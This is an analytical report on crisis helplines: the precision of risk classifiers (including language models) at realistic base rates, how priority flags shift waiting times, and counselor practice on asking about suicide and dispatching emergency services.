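precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

At a base rate of 11%, the share of flags that are correct is (0.87 × 0.11) / [(0.87 × 0.11) + (0.058 × 0.89)], or about 65%. The table applies the same error rates to 10,000 conversations at lower base rates.

| Base rate | Crises | Crises found | False alarms | Precision |
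|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1,100 | 957 | 516 | 65% |
| 1% | 100 | 87 | 574 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 9 | 579 | 1.5% |

A classifier whose flags are right about two times in three where it was tested will be right far less often at a service where crises are a hundred times rarer, because the number of false alarms hardly changes. If 0.1% of conversations at that service involve a crisis, a counselor would open about 65 flagged conversations to find one.

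Accuracy can hide a model's failure to detect any high-risk cases. One model that Ma and colleagues trained labelled every Arabic call in the high-risk test "no", yet it was 70% accurate because only 30% of the calls were high-risk. The 90.2% accuracy that Crisis Text Line reported for its PMI model is therefore little evidence of how well that model detects risk.

Swaminathan and colleagues reduced false alarms by first discarding every message that contained none of 275 listed words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "feel terrible". In October 2022 patients sent 102,471 messages, of which only 0.55% were crises. 9,795 messages passed this filter, and between 5% and 6% of them were crises, ten times the original share. The logistic regression then classified the remaining messages with a specificity of 97% and a precision of 66%. Without the filter, the same error rates would have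 given a precision of about 15%. The reported rates imply that the system flagged about 820 messages that month, of which about 540 were real crises.

The same system had scored much worse in an earlier test on 481 stored messages, a third of them crises. It found 99% of the crises, but its specificity was 12%, so it flagged nearly every message. The researchers had chosen messages that patients sent in the week before a recorded crisis. The harmless ones were often gloomy and hard to distinguish from crisis messages, whereas in daily use most patients write to thank someone or move an appointment. Messages to a crisis service are more like those in the earlier test, because nearly everyone who writes to one is distressed.

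### Large language models on hotline data

The newest studies use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Researchers can ask a model about a transcript without giving it any examples (zero-shot use), or they can train it further on labeled conversations (fine-tuning). Both 2026 studies described here used transcripts of telephone calls.

Ma and colleagues used 383 calls to the Lebanese helpline, each five to ten minutes long. Software at the helpline transcribed the calls and removed names, so the recordings never left the building. The researchers counted a call as high-risk if the operator noted thoughts of suicide with a method, some intent to act or a specific plan. They fine-tuned several models on the Arabic transcripts and on machine translations into English.

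The test set for high risk had 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk. The best English model found 16 of the 18 and raised 6 false alarms, a sensitivity of 89% and a precision of 73%. The best Arabic model found 12 and raised 3 false alarms. Before fine-tuning, the English model had found 11 and the Arabic model none. With so few calls, the 95% interval for the English model's sensitivity runs from 67% to 97%, and choosing the best of many models on the same 60 calls tends to overstate its performance. The 30% base rate also raises precision. If 2% of calls were high-risk, the English model's error rates would give a precision of about 11%.

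*Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (Chiba, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain from fine-tuning. Two experts sorted 154 calls to a Chinese hotline into no crisis, low crisis, and medium-to-high crisis. A zero-shot model classified 45.5% of the calls correctly, compared with 37% for always choosing the largest group. A much smaller fine-tuned model classified 80.5% correctly, using transcripts to which the team had added notes about the caller's voice, such as sobbing or a trembling tone. Without these notes, which a text service never has, accuracy fell to 76.4%. The results don't include sensitivity or precision for the medium-to-high crisis group.

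These zero-shot results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less training. Deciding what to compare them with will remain difficult. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, cite a study in which GPT-4 predicted suicide plans with a sensitivity of 62% and a precision of 60%, while clinicians had 53% and 70%. The clinicians missed nearly half the cases, and a model with the same sensitivity would too. For their own study, Thomas and colleagues chose 100 krisenchat users, 25 from each of four risk levels. Equal groups make it easier to compare raters, but they don't show what precision would be in a real queue.

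The table puts the main results side by side. Because the labels and base rates differ so much, it can't serve as a ranking.

| Classifier | Text it read | Base rate | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line, neural ensemble | Opening messages | Not given | 86% | Not given |
| Xu and colleagues, 2021 | Whole conversation | 11% (implied) | 87% | 65% |
| Broadbent and colleagues, neural network | Whole conversation | 14.7% | 62% | 60% |
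| Swaminathan and colleagues, stored messages | One message | 33% | 99% | 35% |
| Swaminathan and colleagues, daily use | One message | 0.55% | 98% | 66% |
| Ma and colleagues, best English model | Whole call | 30% | 89% | 73% |

### How classifiers fail and how testing reveals it

An overall score doesn't show which kinds of language cause the errors, so someone has to read the misclassified conversations. For *Developing and validating a parser-based suicidality detection model*, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2023) read 1,267 sessions from a Hong Kong text counseling service, all containing keywords related to suicide. The keyword was a false alarm in 585 sessions (46%). Negation, as in "I'm not suicidal," caused 14% of the false alarms. Another 19% were about someone else, such as a friend who had died, and 30% were about the past, such as thoughts the person had years ago. The remaining 37%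 had other causes.

The team wrote grammatical rules to catch such cases, which corrected 105 of the 297 false alarms in the test half. But the rules also dismissed some texters who were suicidal, lowering sensitivity from 100% to 96%. The original 100% was guaranteed because the sample included only sessions with a keyword, which left out texters who expressed suicidal thoughts in other words.

A model can also learn to distinguish the writer's own wish to die from statements about or by other people if those statements have their own labels. PsyGUARD has one category for questions about suicide, including how to help a suicidal friend, and another for abuse aimed at the writer, such as an ex-boyfriend telling her to go to hell.

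Jokes are harder to test for. Young people use the language of suicide casually, and in *Triaging Casual from Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) studied private Instagram conversations of people aged 13 to 21 to find a way to tell casual uses from serious ones. If a labeler recognizes a joke and the model doesn't, the test counts a false alarm. If both take the joke seriously, the test counts a success. The labeler and the model can also both make the more dangerous mistake of dismissing a real warning that the writer has disguised as a joke.

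The errors caused by indirect language are mostly missed crises. In the Cerebral study, the phrase list missed messages with phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". The paper reports four such crises in its analysis of failures, but one of its tables lists 28 among the messages that the list had discarded. With 28, the list's sensitivity would be 95% instead of the reported 99.3%. Even 28 may be too low, since the team learned of a missed crisis only if another staff member noticed and reported it. To measure such misses properly, reviewers would have to read a random sample of unflagged messages. At a base rate below 1%, they would have to read hundreds of messages to find a few crises, and far more to find any that the system had missed.

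Ma and colleagues also found that their best models were better at identifying high-risk calls than calls in which people expressed a wish to be dead or general thoughts of suicide. People who talk about a plan tend to do so directly, while milder suicidal thoughts sound much like ordinary distress. A classifier tuned to explicit plans may therefore miss people at an earlier stage.

A model can fail completely on an unfamiliar dialect. Levantine Arabic, which callers in Lebanon speak, differs from standard written Arabic. In the test for milder risk, one model trained on Arabic dialects flagged every call, so it had perfect sensitivity but no practical use. Its macro-F1, an average of the F1 scores for the two groups, was about as low as that of a model that flagged nobody. Readers need both sensitivity and precision to tell these two models apart.

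A classifier can also do well on average but poorly for one group of people. Swaminathan and colleagues checked the results for patients aged 18 to 21 separately, because younger people may use different slang, and found a sensitivity of 98% and a precision of 70%. That group had only about 40 crises, so the result is uncertain. Broadbent and colleagues could not make such a check because they had no information on age, sex or ethnicity.

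Testing has to continue after launch, because results vary even over a few weeks. In October 2022, the Cerebral system's daily precision ranged from 48% to 85%, and its daily sensitivity from 89% to 100%. Staff clicked a button to mark each flagged message as appropriate or inappropriate, which gave the company a running measure of precision and new examples for retraining, but no record of crises the system had missed.

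## Deciding whom to answer first

A classifier helps a waiting texter only if it changes who gets the next free counselor. The simplest rule is first come, first served. It needs no software, and texters gain nothing by exaggerating. But an urgent message can sit behind many less urgent ones, as Swaminathan and colleagues point out. The alternative is triage, which orders people by urgency. In Caring's *A text for help*, Crisis Text Line's Bob Filbin compares triage to treating a bullet wound before a broken leg.

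When Crisis Text Line opened in 2013, counselors read through the waiting messages and decided by instinct who needed help most. Wallace (2016), in *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster*, reports that by April 2016 software ranked the texters and counselors no longer saw the queue. They clicked a button marked "Help Another Texter" and got the person at the top. The service said that conversations with its priority flag, "code orange", were six times more likely than others to include thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and nine times more likely to end with the counselor contacting emergency services.

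### Published waiting times

All the waiting times for Crisis Text Line come from the service itself, including a before-and-after comparison that Swaminathan and colleagues cite. The figures for the US Lifeline, which became 988 in 2022, come from federal sources, including SAMHSA's *Performance Metrics* for March 2024 and the GAO audit.

| Service and period | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
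| Crisis Text Line, two days after the November 2016 election | Flagged texters | Answered in 39 seconds on average |
| Crisis Text Line, after December 2017 | High-risk texters | 94% answered in under 5 minutes |
| Crisis Text Line, undated comparison | High-risk texters | Median wait cut from 8 minutes to 3 |
| US Lifeline, 2020 | Everyone | About 30% of chats and 56% of texts answered |
| 988, March 2024 | Everyone | 92% of chats answered, in 62 seconds on average; nearly 100% of texts, in 52 seconds |
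| 988, monthly range, July 2022 to September 2025 | Everyone | 70% to 99% of chats and 82% to 100% of texts answered |

The 94% may not be a measured result, since Crisis Text Line wrote that it was "now positioned to service" that share of high-risk texters within five minutes. In the undated comparison, a quarter of high-risk texters still waited more than 11 minutes after the change, so the two figures can't cover the same period and use the same definition of high risk. The service's figures don't show how long the other texters waited. If "high-risk" means flagged by the software, the figures also leave out everyone in danger whom the software missed.

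The Lifeline's figures cover everyone who contacts it, but its average waits leave out people who gave up, because only answered contacts have a time to answer. Triage is hardly needed when the queue is short, as in March 2024, when only 35 of 79,931 texts went unanswered. Three months later, text and chat volume jumped and answer rates fell. Answer rates were low again from June to September 2025, which officials attributed to more texts and longer conversations.

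### How a flag redistributes the waiting

A small example shows what a flag can and can't do. Suppose one counselor takes one conversation at a time. Texters arrive at random, conversation lengths vary at random (following an exponential distribution), and conversations fill 90% of the counselor's time. This share is the load, ρ. If the counselor answers people in order, the average wait, measured in average conversation lengths, is:

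wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

Now suppose flagged texters go first, though the counselor never breaks off a conversation to take one. If flagged texters account for a share f of the counselor's time, the average waits are:

flagged = ρ / (1 − f)

not flagged = ρ / [(1 − f) × (1 − ρ)]

If flagged texters account for 10 percentage points of the 90% load, f is 0.1. They wait 1.0 conversation lengths and the rest wait 10. If the software flags 87% of texters, f is 0.87 × 0.9, or 0.783, so flagged texters wait 4.1 conversation lengths and the rest wait 41. A real service has many counselors, which shortens every wait, so the table also shows results for 50 counselors at the same load, with conversations averaging 45 minutes.

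| | One counselor: flagged | One counselor: others | 50 counselors: flagged | 50 counselors: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 9 | 9 | 3.3 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Narrow flag (10 of 90 points) | 1.0 | 10 | 22 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| Broad flag (87% of texters) | 4.1 | 41 | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

The average over all texters is the same in every row, because a flag only moves waiting time from some people to others. Wallace reports that overall waits at Crisis Text Line fell by about 30% after the software took over, which reordering alone can't explain. Filbin attributes the drop to counselors no longer spending time reading through the queue.

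A high-risk texter whom the flag misses waits with the others, so the narrow flag lengthens that person's wait from 9 conversation lengths to 10, and the broad flag lengthens it to 41. If the narrow flag finds 86% of high-risk texters, the sensitivity that Crisis Text Line reported for its neural model, high-risk texters wait 2.3 conversation lengths on average. That average includes the 14% whom the flag misses, who wait 10. With the broad flag, high-risk texters would wait 4.1 on average even if it found every one of them. Lowering the threshold to avoid misses can therefore make high-risk texters wait longer on average, because they share priority with more false alarms.

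The example assumes that texters arrive at a steady rate and never give up, and that conversations have the same average length in both groups. In *Using Discrete-Event Simulation to Model Web-Based Crisis Counseling Service Operation*, Chiang, Law and Yip (2024) studied Open Up, a 24-hour text service for young people in Hong Kong. They found that chats averaged 50 minutes when counselors rated the risk low, 72 when they rated it medium, and 92 when they rated it high or a crisis. Medium-risk and higher-risk chats made up 11% of all chats but took about 15% of the counselors' time. Putting them first would barely change the result for the narrow flag. Chat lengths also varied less than the example assumes, which would shorten every wait by about 30%.

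The assumption about patience is much less realistic. Open Up answers people in order of arrival. In a simulation that closely matched its results for November 2020, 41% of the people who had accepted the terms of service reached a counselor almost at once, 9% reached one after waiting, and about half left before reaching one. About six in seven of those who had to wait gave up. A high-risk texter who isn't flagged may therefore leave during the longer wait and never talk to a counselor.

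### The Kids Help Phone flag

Kids Help Phone's priority flag rated 87% of 703,975 conversations between January 2018 and February 2023 as medium risk, 13% as high and almost none as low (*FAIIR*, Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues, 2024). The paper puts the low group at 0.0001%, which would be less than one conversation, so the figure is probably a proportion of 0.0001, or about 70 conversations. An algorithm owned by Crisis Text Line rates the risk from the texter's first few words. Any of 56 English or 73 French words in an initial message moves the texter to a higher level.

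These shares don't fit the paper's definitions. Medium risk should mean that the texter expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but counselors' most common tag was anxiety or stress, and it seems unlikely that nearly everyone opened with either suicide or self-harm, so medium looks more like the default. High risk should mean imminent risk, but few people mention a plan, the means and a timeframe in their first words, so alarming words probably trigger the flag instead.

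The effect on the queue depends on which groups go first, and the paper does not explain how the platform uses each level. If only the 13% rated high have priority, the formulas give waits of 1.0 and 10.2, about the same as for the narrow flag. If those rated medium also had priority, nearly everyone would, and the queue would return to order of arrival. In either case, a texter who describes suicidal thoughts without using any of the listed words may wait in the same group as someone worried about an exam.

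FAIIR itself is a different tool, which suggests issue tags to reduce counselors' paperwork. It combines three language models and chooses from 19 tags, such as bullying, grief and suicide. In testing, it found 87% of the conversations that counselors had tagged "Suicide", with a precision of 63%. When the team then ran it in the background on 84,832 newer conversations, its average sensitivity across all tags fell from 81% to 79%. Twelve counselors also reviewed 40 conversations, many chosen for their difficulty. The reviewers' tags agreed more with FAIIR's tags than with the original counselors' tags (average F1 of 0.64 and 0.47).

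Obadinma and colleagues suggest triage as a future use for FAIIR, but it would need changes first. They trained it on whole conversations, while only the opening messages are available when triaging a queue. They also added a first sentence to each conversation stating its priority level, so FAIIR partly depends on the priority flag it would replace.

### When demand jumps

In the two days after the 2016 election, Crisis Text Line's volume rose fourfold. The same increase in the one-counselor example would raise the load from 90% to 360%, and the queue would grow until more counselors arrived or people gave up. But texters flagged by the narrow flag would take up only 40% of the counselor's time, and their average wait would rise only from 1.0 to 1.7 conversation lengths. With the broad flag, the counselor couldn't keep up even with the flagged texters. It is therefore plausible that flagged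 texters could wait an average of 39 seconds in a surge that left everyone else waiting a very long time.

Crisis Text Line had another surge on December 1, 2017, when a viral Instagram post brought record volume and hundreds of volunteers logged on to help. The service reports that its software moved a texter who wrote that they had taken an overdose to the top of the queue, and that a counselor replied within 20 seconds. The flag can therefore work during a surge, but a single case chosen by the service doesn't show how often it does.

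At 988, texts and chats that wait too long go to national backup centers, which answered about 58% of all texts between July 2022 and September 2025. The backup centers were therefore the main text service for much of that period, rather than a reserve for surges. Local centers' share of texts has grown, reaching 43% in September 2025.

Most busy periods are easier to predict than a viral post. De Boer, Mérelle and colleagues studied about 250,000 chats and 175,000 calls to 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, in *A Call Center Model for Online Mental Health Support*. Chats peaked at around 8 p.m. Most media events, including reports of celebrity suicides, had no effect on demand or raised it for only a day or two. Statistical models of past daily volume gave the best forecasts for up to about five weeks ahead.

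Chiang and colleagues used a simulation of Open Up to test ways of handling a service's regular peaks. In the simulation, 46% of the people who gave up did so between 7 p.m. and midnight. Raising the daily number of counselors from 15 to 24, with the extra staff at the worst hours, increased the share of visitors who reached a counselor from 37% to 55%. Cutting the average chat to 40 minutes added only about 3 percentage points.

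Fixing a software fault would add about 4 points. Open Up's system did not remove people who had left the queue, so counselors had to open each abandoned chat and fill in a form to close it. The abandoned chats also inflated the queue position shown to people still waiting, which may have led some of them to leave.

### Updating the order and overruling it

A flag based only on the opening messages can't reflect what a texter adds while waiting. Someone might start with "hi" and mention a plan two minutes later. Software that rescored the conversation after each message could move that person up the queue. But rescoring wouldn't help a texter who sends one vague message and then waits quietly.

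Response time also depends on how often the software runs. At Cerebral, an online mental health company, it checked for new messages every ten minutes. In October 2022, the median time from a patient's message to an alert was between 8 and 11 minutes, depending on the day, and staff then reviewed the alert within about a minute.

Swaminathan and colleagues compare this with an average wait of more than nine hours before the system existed. That comparison overstates the gain because the earlier figure is an average for chat messages in general, while the later one is a median for flagged messages. A few very long waits can raise an average without affecting a median.

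Cerebral's staff reviewed every flagged message before anyone contacted the patient. Unflagged messages still reached staff through the usual route, so a miss by the software delayed help but did not rule it out. Crisis Text Line's button gave counselors less opportunity to correct the software. Filbin said the button took the pressure off counselors, but a counselor who can't see the queue can't notice an urgent message that the software has ranked too low. A supervisor watching the queue could catch such messages.

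At 113, each chat goes first to a triage worker, who can handle up to five at once. The worker checks whether the person has come to the right helpline or needs emergency care, and judges how experienced a counselor they need. During the day, about half of the chats go on to a counselor, and these take priority over waiting phone calls.

A triage chat lasts 19 minutes on average, so the worker learns far more than software can from a few opening messages. But people wait for triage in order of arrival, so an urgent texter can still be stuck behind others.

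### Fairness to those who wait

Triage makes some people wait longer so that others can wait less, and the people who wait longer usually don't know it. The Social Science Research Council warns that AI is changing who gets help first on helplines, often with little public scrutiny. A service could show this trade-off by publishing how long flagged and unflagged texters wait and how many in each group give up. It could also limit the harm by moving up anyone who has waited beyond a set time.

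Open Up once used a chatbot that asked people about their own risk and ordered the queue by their answers. The chatbot rated 30% of its cases as high-risk or in crisis, while counselors gave those ratings to 1% of the cases they screened. Open Up suspended the system in November 2019 after spot checks showed that some people were overstating their condition to jump the queue. If texters learned which words trigger a priority flag, some could use them to do the same, and people who described their situation honestly would then wait longer.

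Chiang and colleagues suggest sending repeat users to a separate care program at peak times to free counselors for other users, but they say this would first require a valid way to screen for risk. Counselors rated 0.78% of repeat users' chats as high-risk or in crisis, compared with 0.62% of other users' chats, so there is no sign that repeat users are in less danger.

Language can also affect the wait. The 988 backup centers work only in English, so texts to the Spanish-language service can't go to them, and those texts have no maximum time in the queue. Kids Help Phone's English and French word lists differ in length, and a flag may work better in one language than in the other. Among the 17% of texters who had filled in a survey, Obadinma and colleagues found similar results for FAIIR's issue tags across gender, ethnicity and other groups, but that comparison doesn't cover the priority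 flag.

### A language model as first contact

Newer proposals would have everyone talk to a language model before joining the queue for a counselor. *When AI Listens First* (2026) analyzes such a helpline mathematically, taking into account that callers wait and some give up. A chatbot answers every call, tries to detect risk, offers emotional support, and then passes some callers to human counselors. The paper finds that improving the chatbot's risk detection or emotional support does not necessarily make the helpline work better.

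The queue example suggests one way this could happen. A more sensitive chatbot may send more people to counselors, including more false alarms. The line then gets longer, and some of the people the chatbot correctly identified leave before a counselor answers. A more supportive chatbot could have a similar effect if it kept people in line who would otherwise have left.

The paper also finds that, under mild conditions, designers should put all their effort into either triage or support instead of dividing it. The better choice depends on how effective each is and how much one helps the other. This result comes from a simplified model, not a trial. In practice, a helpline could hardly accept a chatbot that comforts people well but ignores signs of danger. *From Waitlists to Well-Being* (Cai, Likvornik and Zychlinski, 2026) applies a similar model to therapy waitlists, where supervised chatbots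 could support patients until a therapist is free.

*When AI Listens First* advises helplines to measure how their own callers behave before designing such a system. This matters because many people may leave before reaching a counselor, as about half of those in Open Up's queue did. A helpline would also need to learn whether people describe their risk differently if they know a chatbot's assessment determines when they can talk to a person.

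## Asking about suicide and deciding when to call emergency services

Once a counselor joins, they can ask about dangers that the opening messages did not mention. At first, Crisis Text Line did not train its volunteers to ask everyone about suicide, because it feared the question might suggest the idea to someone who had not been thinking about it.

### The always-ask policy

In early 2019 the service changed its policy to "always ask", which aims to ask about suicide in every conversation. Its founder, Nancy Lublin, said in Tri States Public Radio's interview *What We've Learned From The Data On Crisis Counseling Via Text Message* that counselors should ask between the 8th and the 20th message. They should first express care and then ask directly, using "killing yourself" or "death or dying" instead of the word "suicide". Becka Ross, the service's chief program officer, gave an example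 in Good Good Good's *Asking the Hard Questions Doesn't Have To Be Scary*, in which the counselor tells the texter that they care and then writes, "With all that you have going on, are you thinking about ending your life?"

The reason to ask everyone about suicide is that some people who are thinking about death show little or no sign of it. Ross reports that 67% of texters are sharing something they have never told anyone. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, a model that estimated people's need for help from their own written descriptions also tended to miss suicidal thoughts. Adding an explicit question about them improved the model, partly because of how the researchers had defined need.

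The 988 Lifeline's guide for counselors, a supplement to the *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends raising the subject of suicide sooner, within about five minutes or five to seven messages. It requires two questions in every conversation: "Have you had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today?" and "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?" Counselors may reword them if they get the same information. The second question is urgent because someone who has already acted may need an ambulance right away. Conversations on Shout average about 40 messages, so a counselor who waits until the 20th to ask could be halfway through.

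Most published guidance also contradicts Lublin's advice to avoid the word "suicide". Samaritans' *How to interrupt someone's suicidal thoughts* suggests asking "are you having suicidal thoughts?", and the suicide prevention resource Stay Alive suggests "Are you thinking about suicide?" *Having a conversation about suicide*, from the British youth charity The Mix, explains that using the word shows people they can talk openly. Lublin said the service's data supported avoiding it, but gave no figures.

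Berman and Silverman conclude in *How to Ask About Suicide?* that nobody yet knows which wording works best. Some wordings are easier to misunderstand than others, though. A texter whose mother has just died may well be thinking about death but not suicide, and someone who injures themselves without wanting to die may say yes to a question about self-harm. Asking about "suicide" or "killing yourself" avoids these misunderstandings.

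The evidence against negative phrasing is better. Berman and Silverman cite a study of British psychiatrists, who phrased 75% of their questions about suicide in the negative, as in "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" Patients were significantly more likely to deny suicidal thoughts when asked this way.

### What the service's own figures can show

Lublin said that texters' satisfaction rose from 85% in early 2019 to 87% at the end of the year, and attributed some of the rise to the new policy. But there was no comparison group, and changes in waiting times, training or the mix of texters could also have moved satisfaction by two points. If the question drove some people away, they would probably be less likely to fill in the survey, so satisfaction among those who did could even rise. Satisfaction scores also don't measure whether texters answered the question honestly or were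 safer afterwards.

Ross makes a stronger claim, that asking with an expression of care is "twice as effective" as other methods at calming a texter's thoughts of dying. This comes from an analysis of 75 million messages, but Ross doesn't say what the other methods were or how the service measured the effect. Counselors who start by expressing care may also be better at the rest of the conversation, which could explain some of the difference.

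The advice on timing has a similar weakness. A counselor may ask about suicide at message 35 because the texter has only just mentioned something alarming. Late questions would then be associated with worse conversations even if the timing made no difference. The service could have tested the whole policy by introducing it to a random half of its counselors first.

### Does asking put the idea in someone's head?

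Many people fear that asking about suicide could induce suicidal thoughts. A 2014 review by Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, cites a survey in which a third of 103 English family doctors thought that such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm. The review found 13 papers on the subject, none of which reported a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. In the largest trial, 1,172 high-school students answered questions about suicide and 1,170 did not. Two days later, according to the review, those who had answered the questions were less distressed than the others.

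Later reviews found similar results. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* ("iatrogenic" means caused by care) combined the results of 13 articles and found no significant harmful effect. In *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018) reviewed 18 studies and found that suicidal thoughts fell slightly, by 0.13 standard deviations, from before the questions to after them. The questions may not have caused this fall, because people who feel very bad at the start of a study often feel somewhat better later anyway.

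Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling eight studies that compared people who had been asked with people who had not. They found that asking had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behavior, self-injury or distress, but said more trials with a low risk of bias are needed to be sure.

Some people may feel worse after being asked about suicide even if the average change is zero. Dazzi and colleagues describe a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder and past suicide attempts, who rated how suicidal they felt before and after each assessment session. The ratings rose in 125 of 764 sessions and fell in 134. Ordinary ups and downs could produce that pattern, but 44 of the women gave a higher rating after at least one session. A counselor therefore has good reason to ask about suicide and to notice how the texter reacts.

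Text services also hear from children. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* summarizes a 2026 study by Laura Hennefield and colleagues, who sent 192 children short questionnaires about suicidal thoughts for a year. Children with a history of such thoughts received them weekly and the others monthly. Being asked more often was not associated with more suicidal thoughts in either group. The estimate for children without a history was slightly positive, but chance could explain this. The study had no group of children who were never asked.

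These studies measured the effect of asking about suicide, mostly on people who had agreed to take part in research, but not the effect of what a crisis service might do with the answer, which can include sending the police.

### From thoughts to timeframe

At Crisis Text Line, when a texter says yes to having suicidal thoughts, the counselor asks about a plan, the means and a timeframe. The answers help the counselor decide what to do next by showing what the danger is, whether the means are within reach, and how long the counselor and texter have to reduce the danger. A texter who has suicidal thoughts but no plan still needs support, but has no chosen means to put out of reach that night.

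The 988 Lifeline organizes its assessment around desire, intent, capability and buffers. Buffers are whatever protects the person, such as a friend nearby or a reason to live. Crisis Text Line's four questions cover only the danger, and its counselors discuss what protects the texter when they plan for safety. None of the four questions separately covers whether the texter has already acted, as the second 988 question does.

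Neither assessment can predict what someone will do. Mad in America's *Meta-Analysis Finds Asking About Suicidal Thoughts Does Not Predict Suicide* reports on Catherine McHugh and colleagues' meta-analysis of 70 studies, which found only a weak association between stated suicidal thoughts and later suicide. Many people who have such thoughts never act on them, and some who die by suicide had denied having any.

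Distinguishing a vague wish to be dead from an intention to end one's life may also help less in judging risk than the order of the questions implies. Berman and Silverman cite data on 43 patients who reported suicidal thoughts the last time a clinician asked before their deaths. About as many had reported passive thoughts, such as wishing to be dead, as active thoughts of ending their lives.

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) discusses a psychiatric argument that the word "imminent" overstates how well anyone can predict suicide. Risk can change from minute to minute, so no one can reliably say who will act within a day. Drapeau directs research at Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the 988 network, and wants it to define "imminent" more precisely. Questions about suicide are more useful for finding out what would make the next few hours safer than for predicting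 who will act.

### Making the next few hours safer

The simplest step is to put distance between the texter and the means of suicide, for example by having the texter move the means to another room or give them to someone else. Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, call the evidence for restricting access to means robust, but they are referring to changes in the environment that protect whole populations. A promise made by text is weaker because the counselor can't see whether the texter has kept it.

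The counselor and texter then make a safety plan. The 988 guide lists six parts: warning signs of a crisis, ways of coping, distractions, people the texter can turn to, professional help, and a safe environment. Ideally the texter has the plan in writing, which a text conversation already provides. A trusted person can do things a counselor can't, such as sit with the texter or hold on to the means of suicide overnight.

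Spahn and colleagues describe a study of 112 users of a Canadian text service, in which exchanges with more words included fuller exploration of the problem and more thorough planning. Length may not be the cause, since texters who are willing to plan probably also write more, but a strict time limit could still cut planning short. Some American crisis counselors told CrisisCrowd in a 2023 survey that their centers routinely asked them to keep certain calls and chats to 15 minutes.

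An invented conversation shows the order of the steps. A student writes that they failed a course, that their parents don't know and that they are tired of everything. The counselor asks what happened and acknowledges how alone the student sounds. In the tenth message, the counselor writes, "I'm glad you told me this, and I care how tonight goes for you. Are you thinking about killing yourself?"

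The student replies, "kind of. yeah." The counselor thanks them for being honest and asks whether they have thought about how they would do it. The student says they have. The counselor asks whether what they would need is nearby, and the student says it is in the room. The counselor then asks when, and the student answers, "tonight prob."

The student now has suicidal thoughts, a plan, the means and a near timeframe. The counselor first asks, "Could you put it somewhere hard to reach while we talk?" rather than calling 911. The student hesitates, then gives it to a roommate, who agrees to stay up with them. The counselor and student write down what usually sets off the worst moments, what has helped before, and whom to contact in the morning. Before they finish, the counselor asks again about tonight. If the student had refused each suggestion, or gone silent after "tonight prob", the counselor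 would have turned to a supervisor.

### Who decides, and how responders find the texter

Crisis Text Line's supervisors start an emergency dispatch only if they have reason to believe that the texter will otherwise act on suicidal thoughts. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counselors at 988 centers to first try to involve the person in their own safety and to use the least invasive response that will work. Sending emergency services without consent is a last resort, for when someone at imminent risk remains unwilling or unable to act for their own safety, or when an attempt is already in progress. In either case, the counselor must request help "with or without" consent.

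The 988 policy requires each center to have a supervisor available at all hours, who should "ideally" approve a dispatch beforehand. At one center, Mental Health Minnesota, the *988 policies and procedures* have the counselor judge whether risk is imminent, in consultation with a supervisor "if available". A supervisor must review every dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours, and consider whether something less invasive would have worked.

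Responders can't get a texter's address from an area code. Crisis Text Line gives a local 911 center the texter's phone number and carrier while the counselor keeps texting. The service may also have an IP address, and counselors may ask for a name and home address, according to Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026). Counselors at 988 can't see a person's exact location either, but they can ask 911 to find it, CBS News reports. They can't transfer the conversation, so they must relay the details to the dispatcher themselves, according to an article for 911 staff from Naylor Network.

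The technology for locating wireless callers can be very precise. A supplement to Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) describes a technique in which the carrier puts the phone into an emergency mode that turns on GPS, wifi and Bluetooth, even if the owner has switched them off. Even so, according to Drapeau's figures for April to September 2021, responders did not find the person in 952 of 9,145 dispatches, or about one in ten.

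### How often it happens

In January 2020, Crisis Text Line reported dispatching emergency services in 0.82% of conversations, or about 28 times a day. The same post also says that "only 40% of that 1%" of imminent-risk conversations end in dispatch, which contradicts the first figure because it would be 0.4% of all conversations. At 0.82%, 28 dispatches a day would mean about 3,400 conversations a day. At 0.4%, they would mean 7,000 a day, or more than 2.5 million a year, far above the 1.5 million the service handled in 2025. Probably about 2% of conversations reached imminent risk, and 40% of those ended in dispatch.

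Drapeau's figures for the Lifeline cover only telephone calls, but they show how many dispatches took place without consent.

| Service and period | Contacts | Any dispatch | Without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line, reported in 2020 | Texts | 0.82% | Not given |
| Shout, up to April 2024 | Texts | About 1.3% | Not given |
| Lifeline, 163 centers, April to September 2021 | 557,567 calls | 1.6% | 0.7% |
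| Lifeline, centers that sent in data, fiscal years 2020 to 2023 | 1,968,317 calls | 2.0% | 0.8% |

If 0.7% of the 15.8 million calls that 988 received up to March 2026 led to dispatch without consent, that small share would still be about 110,000 calls.

The percentage is also of little use to someone deciding whether to admit to a plan. In the 2021 data, dispatches without consent equaled 26% of the calls that counselors classed as imminent risk. The true share may be lower, because centers counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately and the two groups may not fully overlap. But for a caller with a plan for tonight, the chance of a dispatch without consent is still much higher than the "less than 2%" in the 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters*.

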